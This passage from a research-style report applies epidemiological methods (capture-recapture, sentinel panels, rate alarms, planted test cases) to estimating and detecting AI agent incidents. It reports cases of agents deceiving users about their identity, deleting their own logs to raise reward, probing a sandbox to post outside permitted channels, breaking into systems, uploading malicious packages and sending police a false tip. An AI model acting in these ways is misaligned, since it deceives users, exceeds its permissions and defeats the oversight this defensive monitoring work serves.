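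The formula also assumes that every case has the same chance of getting onto a given list. In practice, a dramatic failure at a famous company is more likely than an obscure one to be on both. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that databases based on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies and organisations. This can distort the estimate even if the people who compile the lists never look at each other's work. In this invented example, each list has 80% of the famous incidents but only 10% of the obscure ones:

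| | True number | On each list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous incidents | 100 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| Obscure incidents | 1,900 | 190 | 19 | 1,823 |
| All incidents together | 2,000 | 270 | 83 | 873 |

Estimating each group separately and adding the results gives 1,923, which is close to the truth, while a single calculation for all the groups misses more than half the incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) also estimates each group separately, and it estimates the deaths in unrecorded incidents as well as the number of those incidents. It would be useful to estimate the damage from agents separately from the number of incidents too, because if the missing incidents are mostly minor, doubling the estimated number of incidents doesn't double the estimated damage.

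Matching errors can raise or lower the estimate. If analysts overlooked four of the 12 matches in the earlier example, the estimated total would rise from 2,200 to about 3,180. If they wrongly matched four extra pairs, it would fall to about 1,690. The Belgian researchers could match patients by date of birth, sex and postcode, but a post about a deleted folder may give only the product and a rough date. The databases also store different details, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC structure their data differently.

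*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) measured the effect of poor matching on records of individual agent actions. Theodoro knew the true number of actions and used software to remove some of the log entries. When records were matched by exact identification numbers, the 95% interval contained the true total about 95% of the time in both test environments. When they were matched by what the agent had done, this fell to 89% in one environment and 40% in the other, because different actions could look the same.

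Finally, both lists need the same case definition and period. The Observatory counts an agent that breaks a rule without doing any harm, but the AI Incident Database normally doesn't. If only 200 of the Observatory's 698 incidents meet the database's rules, including all 12 matches, the estimated total falls to about 630. The Observatory's sensitivity is still 32%, but the database's rises from 1.8% to 6%. The larger estimate would therefore have understated the database's sensitivity by counting incidents outside its scope as missed.

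### What a third list adds

Two lists give three counts: cases on both lists, cases only on the first and cases only on the second. An analyst needs all three to estimate the total number of cases and each list's coverage, so no data remain to test whether the lists are independent. Many studies still have only two lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviewed nine capture-recapture studies, eight of which had no third list.

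Three lists give seven counts, which can show that two of the lists overlap too much or too little. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* compared breast cancer patients in a tissue-sample registry, patients discussed at hospital team meetings and patients from a screening programme. The three pairs of lists gave estimated totals of 958, 814 and 766. The registry helped to explain why the meetings and the screening programme gave the highest total. Being on one of those lists roughly halved a patient's odds of being on the other, so they overlapped too little and the estimate was too high. Merging these two lists and comparing the result with the registry gave a total of about 803.

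Adding more lists doesn't remove all the uncertainty. *Incidence and Geographical Variation of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS) in Southern Germany* used five sources to check a register of patients with this nerve disease. The preferred method estimated that 18.9% of cases were missing, but other methods and combinations of sources gave estimates between 15.8% and 35.7%. Even with many lists, an analyst has to make an assumption about the cases that appear on none of them, and can't use the data to test it.

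A third list helps most if it comes from a different kind of source. In another of Theodoro's experiments, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while the software that delivered two activity logs stopped for 15 to 45 seconds. The interruption affected both logs at once, so they tended to miss the same actions. With only these logs, the 95% interval contained the true total in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low, out of a true total of 316 to 353.

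Theodoro then merged the two logs and compared the combined log with a record of the system's final state, which shows what the agents had changed and sent. The interval now contained the true total in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems, mostly on the laptop that ran the experiment. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate falls from 97% to 90%. The result comes from a single test setup, and Theodoro works on a commercial product that handles AI traffic, although the experiment didn't use it.

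For agent incidents, AIAAIC would be a poor third list, because it depends on the same news as the AI Incident Database. Requests to a backup service to restore deleted files might be better. People who lose files have a reason to contact the service whether or not they post about the loss, and the service could ask whether an agent deleted them. This list would cover only deletions, and only those where the person has a backup and knows that an agent was responsible.

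### Events that no list can reach

Kumar and colleagues warn against using the duplicates they merged in the Agent Incident Registry to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found, because their sources overlap and are not a random sample.

The warning applies to the other incident lists too. Adding lists and estimating each group separately can partly correct for cases that are unlikely to be recorded, but not for cases that have no chance of being recorded. Even the Belgian reference centre's 85% refers only to diagnosed infections. The calculation leaves out people who had food poisoning but never gave a sample, because they are on neither list.

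Failures inside companies often never reach a public list. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Only two came from companies that shared them anonymously. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models, so the collection depends heavily on one company's willingness to publish. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or failed to notice.

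Other failures go unrecorded because nobody recognises them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an agent that couldn't start Claude Opus as its user had asked, and instead pretended to be Opus for seven hours before confessing. In another case, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist, then admitted it when confronted. If these systems hadn't admitted the deception, their users might never have had anything to post. An agent's invented figure might also go unreported if nobody checks the report it appears in.

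Some harms never occur as a distinct event. For example, a purchasing agent might slightly favour expensive suppliers across thousands of orders, with no single order looking wrong. For harms that are too private or diffuse to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that provide the systems.

### What sampled audits could add

Random audits of a developer's runs could find some of these hidden failures, as well as help detect concealment. They would also provide an unusually good list for capture-recapture, because every run has the same chance of selection and a viral post can't affect which runs the reviewers see. The share of audited incidents that also appear on a public list directly estimates that list's sensitivity for that developer's runs. If reviewers found 20 incidents and none was on any public list, the lists would probably contain less than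 14% of such incidents, since a higher share would produce at least one match at least 95% of the time.

Finding rare incidents requires large samples, but reviewers can save time by checking a larger share of the runs that an automated monitor has flagged than of the rest. The following figures, for a million runs, are invented.

| | Runs | Runs reviewed | Incidents found | Estimated incidents |
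|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 2,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 998,000 | 10,000 | 2 | about 200 |

The monitor would have caught about 400 of 600 incidents, a sensitivity of 67%. The estimate for the unflagged runs is based on only two cases, so those runs could plausibly contain anywhere from about 24 to 720 incidents, which puts sensitivity between 36% and 94%. That range is wide, but reviewing only the flagged runs would have given no estimate of how many incidents the monitor missed.

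An audit also depends on complete logs. Security measures can show that nobody altered a log entry, but Theodoro points out that they don't reveal entries that were never written. Theodoro cites an experiment in which agents deleted parts of their own logs, sometimes without being asked, when this raised their reward. Capture-recapture doesn't reliably expose such gaps. When simulated log losses fell slightly more often on actions that left no trace in the final state, the 95% interval contained the true total only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before.

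None of the agents in METR's 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them. But an agent that had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to end up in the collection. Comparing the logs with a cloud provider's bills or another company's server logs would reduce the risk of missing such an agent.

The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. Those investigations would help explain known failures, but finding unnoticed ones would require random samples. Neither would cover an open-source agent running a local model on someone's home computer unless the owner kept records and agreed to share them.

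## A worked design for a sentinel network

Nobody has published a complete design for a sentinel network that monitors AI agents. The design below takes some parts from published proposals, credited by name. The choice of panels, the case definition, the alarm rule and the evaluation plan are new and untested. Figures without a named source are invented.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, but concedes that thoroughly tracking agents online is inherently hard. A sentinel network does not require such thorough tracking.

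### Which decisions should it serve?

German and colleagues judge everything else about a surveillance system by its purpose and the planned uses of its data. This network would inform two decisions. The more frequent one is whether to warn a developer that its agents may be breaking limits, and to tell likely targets what to look for. A false warning takes a few hours of log review, so staff can act on incomplete evidence, ideally within a week of the event.

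The rarer decision is whether a developer or regulator should restrict a model, for example by withdrawing one of its tools. A restriction would disrupt many people's work, so the decision should normally wait until cases are confirmed, which may take a month. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Forecasting, Surveillance, and Early Warning* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that decisions made quickly should have an expiry date. A restriction could lapse after 30 days unless new data justified renewing it.

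An attack on RubyGems, the public registry of packages for the Ruby programming language, shows how much difference a week could make. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) dates the agents' first package to 5 May 2026. On 11 and 12 May the agents submitted more than 2,000 packages, and the registry stopped new sign-ups for four days. Its staff had therefore detected the attack within about a week of the first package.

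Finding out whose agents they were took much longer. Kitts and colleagues published their analysis on 11 September, 122 days after the registry closed sign-ups. Their evidence is circumstantial. For example, hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names. Willison (2026) finds it more convincing that the agents fetched the same kind of files as those on the German wiki, using similar tricks. According to Kitts and colleagues, OpenAI had not told the registry that it was responsible.

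If someone had traced the packages to OpenAI by 19 May, the company would have had five days before agents began posting on DSEwiki and 53 days before they got into Hugging Face. OpenAI might not have used that time, since its staff later let a test continue despite a security alert. But without attribution, nobody outside the company could ask it to investigate.

The network would need a named contact at each large developer, who would have three days to say whether a set of suspicious actions came from the developer's agents. Members would send counts every week. For individual incidents, they could follow the deadlines that Abraham and colleagues suggest for mandatory reporting, which range from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest.

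### Four panels

| Panel | Weekly report | Failure it would probably show first |
|---|---|---|
| 300 owners of open-source agents | Number of runs, and any action the owner had forbidden | Lost instructions and ignored stop orders that harm only the owner |
| 100 code projects and the main package registries | Contributions and uploads from apparent agents, and how many broke the rules | Harmful packages and pressure on maintainers |
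| 300 quiet public sites | New text from unknown visitors | Agents that exchange messages or store data where they shouldn't |
| 20 companies that use agents | Summaries of their logs, with runs and violations | Forbidden actions in ordinary office work |

The owners would form a cohort, a fixed group that researchers follow over time. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) proposes studying agents this way and suggests that the method could extend to deployed agents, much as regulators monitor medicines after approval. The paper tested its design in a virtual world, so its findings don't show how deployed agents behave. It also cautions that an agent's behaviour may depend on its tasks, tools and instructions, so owners would need to record changes in all three.

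*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) offers a partial model for the companies. It proposes that institutions track how often their experts override an AI system's output for each type of task, and review any type with a high override rate. The equivalent for agents would be how often employees block or undo an action, which would also capture near misses.

The package registries could be the first panel to detect agents that escape from tests. In Kitts and colleagues' timeline, the RubyGems packages began to appear six days before these agents' first known attempt to edit a public wiki. This is only one case, and the order might be different next time.

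Most of the quiet sites should be real. Decoys are easier to control, but *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind attacks, points out that attacking agents can recognise and avoid them. The large developers would help to confirm cases but would not form a fifth panel, because the network is partly a check on them.

### How many sites?

Suppose that a group of agents escapes from a test and touches each quiet site with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The probability that it touches at least one of *n* sites is:

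1 − 0.99^n = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

With 100 sites, the probability of detecting the event is 63%, and with 500 it is 99%. If staff waited for activity on two sites before raising an alarm, 300 sites would detect the event only 80% of the time.

The 1% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the event touched only one site in 1,000, a network of 300 would detect it 26% of the time, and reaching 95% would take nearly 3,000 sites. Moderators also have to notice and report the activity. If they reported only 60% of it, the effective probability per site would fall from 1% to 0.6%, and 300 sites would detect 84% of events.

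The assumption of independence matters even more. Each row of the following table has 300 sites and an average probability of 1% per site.

| How the event touches sites | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| Each site independently | 95% |
| 30 groups of ten near-identical sites, where agents touch all ten or none | 26% |
| One kind of site, which agents ignore in half of all events and touch with a probability of 2% in the rest | 50% |
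| Two kinds of site, 150 of each, where each event touches one kind with a probability of 2% and ignores the other | 95% |

In the third row, adding more sites of the same kind would never raise detection above 50%, because agents ignore all of them in half of the events. In the fourth row, detection returns to 95% with the same number of sites because the network covers both kinds. A designer with money for another 100 sites should therefore add kinds of sites the network lacks, such as note-sharing services or file hosts, before adding more wikis.

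### A case definition for one harm

The definition covers one harm, an agent acting against an explicit prohibition. It applies when someone with authority over the agent, or over the system it was using, had forbidden the action in words and the agent had received those words. A limit such as "post only to Slack" counts as forbidding everything outside it.

| Tier | Evidence required | Use |
|---|---|---|
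| Suspected | One credible account of a forbidden action | Start an investigation |
| Probable | The wording of the prohibition and a record of the action, with times that show which came first | Calculate the weekly rate and warn developers |
| Confirmed | Complete logs showing that the agent received the prohibition and took the action itself, with two reviewers agreeing independently | Consider restricting a model |

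Reviewers would also note whether the prohibition was still in the context when the model acted. If the software had dropped it, as in Yue's case, the problem would need a different fix than if the model had ignored it.

Recent incidents can help test the definition's wording. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to Slack. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox so it could post them on GitHub. This clearly meets the definition, and OpenAI could confirm it from its logs.

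A false murder tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form, and in July the model used it to submit an invented sighting in an unsolved homicide. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

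Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which banned logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and "destructive" submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". Reviewers could disagree about whether a false tip is destructive. The simplest rule is to keep a case at "suspected" if reviewers have to argue that a broad word like "destructive" covers the action.

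The definition also leaves out serious events. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the prompt in the break-ins that Anthropic found in July set no limits on what Claude could access. Nobody had explicitly forbidden the break-ins, so they would not meet the definition. The network would need a separate definition for unauthorised access, and a list of harmful actions to count even when nobody had thought to forbid them.

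### Three reports and what each tier costs

| Invented report | Evidence | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| A designer writes that an agent deleted client photographs after an order never to delete anything | A screenshot of the deletion and an apology, but not of the order | Suspected |
| A shop reports that its agent emailed 40 customers despite a standing ban on sending emails | The dated ban and the mail server's records, but the agent's log has expired and an employee may have approved the emails | Probable |
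| A wholesaler reports that an agent changed a live price list | The full log, with the ban and the command that broke it, and two reviewers who agree | Confirmed |

If the designer later found the log and it contained only the words "be careful with the photos", reviewers would discard the case. They would still count it among the reports they had investigated, as the polio programme does with cases of paralysis that turn out to have other causes.

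The next table assumes that the owners and companies together run agents a million times a week, with 100 true cases.

| Reports counted | Number | True cases | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tiers | 200 | 70 | 70% | 35% | 2 days |
| Probable and confirmed | 50 | 41 | 41% | 82% | 7 days |
| Confirmed only | 20 | 19 | 19% | 95% | 25 days |

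Counting all reports is fastest, but a widely shared story could double the number of mistaken reports within days. Confirmed cases are the most reliable but arrive too late for a warning within a week. The weekly rate therefore counts both probable and confirmed cases. It misses more than half of the true cases but can still track trends if the share it misses stays steady.

### An alarm that allows for growth

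The network should count runs with at least one violation, rather than individual violations, because one persistent agent can break the same rule many times. For the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, the Institute for Security and Technology reports 17 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 15 of them by a single Claude Mythos 5 agent. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports 19 such actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the testers had switched off some of the developers' safeguards.

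The weekly rate is the number of such runs per 100,000 runs. Staff calculate a baseline rate from a long period without known problems and compare each new week with it:

expected cases = baseline rate × runs this week

threshold = expected cases + 2 × √(φ × expected cases)

Here φ is the variance of the weekly count divided by its mean. It is 1 if cases are independent and higher if they come in clusters, for instance after a faulty update. Abraham and colleagues found ratios of 12 to 14. Their ratio for self-driving cars probably describes press reports, because incidents never exceeded four a month, which is too few to produce a ratio that high. The network would have to measure φ from its own quiet weeks. The following series uses a φ of 2 and a baseline of 5 cases per 100,000 runs.

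| Week | Runs | Cases | Cases per 100,000 runs | Expected cases | Threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | 41 | 5.1 | 40 | 58 | No |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 49 | 4.9 | 50 | 70 | No |
| 3 | 1,300,000 | 67 | 5.2 | 65 | 88 | No |
| 4 | 1,600,000 | 78 | 4.9 | 80 | 105 | No |
| 5 | 1,600,000 | 112 | 7.0 | 80 | 105 | Yes |
| 6 | 1,600,000 | 125 | 7.8 | 80 | 105 | Yes |

Cases nearly doubled between weeks 1 and 4 only because use doubled. An alarm that compared the raw count with the first week's threshold of 58 would have gone off in week 3, when agents were no more likely to break a rule than before. In week 5 use was flat and the rate rose by more than 40%, which points to a change in the agents, their tasks or the reporting. Staff should still publish the count alongside the rate.

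A threshold of two standard deviations produces roughly one false alarm a year for each series. Staff would read the new cases after one week above the threshold and warn the developer after a second week in a row. In the example, they would send the warning after week 6.

A problem with one model may not show in the total. Suppose a model accounts for a tenth of the runs in week 4 and its rate triples. Its expected cases rise from 8 to 24, but the total rises only from 80 to 96, which is below the threshold of 105. A separate series for that model would have a threshold of 16 and would detect the change. Ten such series would produce about 12 false alarms a year, but if weeks are independent, the two-week rule reduces this to about one every four years.

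Runs are also an imperfect denominator, because an agent can break a prohibition only if it has been given one. If users wrote more prohibitions, violations per run would rise even if the agents hadn't changed. The companies could solve this by dividing by only the runs that included a prohibition. Longer tasks would also raise the rate, so the weekly reports should include the hours that agents worked.

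Each series also needs a fixed reference period. If staff recalculated the baseline every week from the latest data, a slow rise could raise the baseline too and never trigger an alarm.

The public sites need different rules. Each of the quietest would use alarms based on its own history, and package registries would compare the number of uploads from new accounts with the usual number.

### The Institute's warning levels

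A minister or company board can't judge how worried to be from a rise in one kind of violation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 5 for that purpose, based on how intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack. The level depends on documented examples of seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

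| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators in the same system, or growing frequency |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
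| 5 | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections don't work and harm occurs at scale |

In August 2026, the Institute placed three sets of incidents at Level 2: the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's first three break-ins and the British tests. It did so because the behaviour had moved beyond test environments and the incidents shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

This is hard to reconcile with the more detailed criteria the Institute had published in February. Its analysts identified two indicators in the Hugging Face case, enough for Level 3. They identified three in the British tests, in which an agent created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Having three indicators is one of the criteria for Level 4.

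Level 4 would still be wrong if incidents must meet all its criteria, because these were not widespread and the British testers found no resulting harm. The wording is unclear about whether meeting one criterion is enough. Level 2 could also fit, because its criteria include "context-specific anomalies" and all three sets of incidents occurred during tests with some safeguards off, no real-time monitoring and a route to the internet. The same facts can support Level 2, Level 3 and perhaps Level 4.

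The scale also has no rates, denominators or time periods. If "multiple" incidents are enough for Level 3, wider use of agents will eventually be enough to reach it. Data from the sentinel network could make the scale's terms more precise. "Sporadic" might mean confirmed cases without a rate alarm, and "consistent patterns" might mean two-week alarms in at least two panels within three months. A level would then expire unless new data supported it.

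Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead grades loss of control by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. These grades are better suited to describing a single incident, while the Institute's levels describe the overall situation. Staff could use both, but neither would replace the weekly rate.

An alarm at Level 4 would probably come too late. The Institute warns that by then systems may already be in large-scale use and people may have too little time to contain them. In December, Institute staff member Verma argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that detection has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. The network should therefore be most sensitive to changes at Levels 2 and 3.

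### Privacy, cost, gaming and fatigue

Companies are unlikely to share prompts and customer records, and they wouldn't have to for the weekly rate. Each would send a table of counts by model and tier, and would share full logs only if it agreed to a review to confirm a case. Small numbers can still identify a member, for instance if only one uses a certain model, so the network would publish only figures that combine at least five members.

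If members sent only counts, staff could not apply a new case definition to earlier records. Members would have to keep their own logs for about a year and recount the cases when the definition changed. For private owners, a plug-in could store the logs on their computer and send only the counts, since an agent's logs may contain other people's emails.

Reviewing reports would probably be the largest cost. If reviewers spent 15 minutes on each of 200 weekly reports, and another three hours on each of the 50 that reach the probable tier or higher, the work would take 200 hours a week, or five to six full-time staff. If the number of reports doubled, reviewers could investigate a random half and double the resulting count, which would make the estimated rate less precise but not biased.

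A company might game the network by leaving its worst runs out of the summary, a developer might train its models to behave well on known sentinel sites, and a competitor might send in invented cases. Random audits of logs would discourage omissions, and keeping the list of sites confidential would make special training harder. Staff should also recalculate every alarm several times, leaving out a different member each time. If the alarm disappears when they leave out one member, they should check that member's data before warning anyone.

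Reporting fatigue would weaken the network more gradually. If a third of the 300 quiet sites stopped reporting, the probability of detecting the event in the earlier example would fall from 95% to 87%. Software can send most weekly reports automatically, including those with no incidents, and payment would help keep maintainers involved. The rate should include only runs from members who reported that week, because otherwise missing reports would look like an improvement.

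### Does early detection need representative data?

According to the National Academies, Lipsitch said that a system for detecting new threats does not need to represent the whole population and should be able to oversample high-risk areas. He contrasted this with measuring how much disease there is, which does require a representative sample.

The network can favour enthusiasts who let their agents run for days and sites that agents are likely to visit. It could then find a new type of failure sooner, but nobody could use the failure rate it records to estimate how often agents in general break prohibitions. That estimate may matter more than early warning to a company or regulator deciding whether a product is safe enough, and it would require a random sample of users or runs.

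The rate alarm falls between these purposes, because it needs a sample whose makeup stays stable, even if it is unrepresentative. Suppose that enthusiasts' agents break prohibitions in 20 of every 100,000 runs and companies' agents in 2. If enthusiasts' share of the runs grew from 10% to 30%, the combined rate would rise from 3.8 to 7.4 per 100,000, although neither group's agents had changed. Staff can prevent this false increase by calculating a rate for each group and combining the rates with fixed weights, as CDC does with its state figures.

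### Testing the network with planted cases

The network should have targets before it starts, so that its staff can't choose favourable ones later. These are for the first year:

| Attribute | Target | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% of planted cases reach "suspected", 40% reach "probable" | 50 planted cases |
| Positive predictive value | 80% of probable cases prove genuine | Full review of a random sample |
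| Timeliness | Half of all warnings go out within 7 days of the event | Log of every alarm |
| Consistency | Kappa of at least 0.7 between reviewers | Independent rating of 200 reports |
| Participation | 90% of members report each week | Weekly returns |
| Response | Developers answer 90% of queries within 3 days | Log of queries |

A planted case is a harmless violation that an evaluator arranges in secret. For example, an owner might agree that at some point in the year a test agent will rename a folder it has been told to leave alone. The evaluator then checks whether the owner notices, whether a report arrives and which tier reviewers assign it. On wikis and registries, the site's operator would have to agree first, since an unannounced test could waste volunteers' time or, as in Philadelphia, reach the police.

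Planted cases can also reveal missing records. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the results of a search through roughly 141,000 test transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that the search missed a separate batch, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR. That batch contained a fourth incident, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

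Marked test transcripts might have exposed the gap. If the missing batch held a tenth of all the transcripts and an evaluator had hidden 30 marked ones among them at random, there would have been a 96% chance that at least one was in the missing batch. When reviewers failed to return that transcript, the evaluator would have known that the search was incomplete.

The cases should vary in difficulty, because otherwise a network that finds only obvious violations would appear more sensitive than it is. One person outside the review team should keep the list of planted cases, remove them from the published figures and step in if a test is about to cause a false public warning. Even 50 cases give only a rough estimate. If the network found 35 of them, its true sensitivity to such cases could be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

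Planted cases measure whether the network detects violations. Lead time needs a separate test using real events, because planted cases can't show whether violations precede serious harm. After a year, an outside evaluator would compare the results with the targets. A panel that missed its targets and produced no warning that anyone used would lose its funding, unless its staff could identify the fault and give a date for fixing it.
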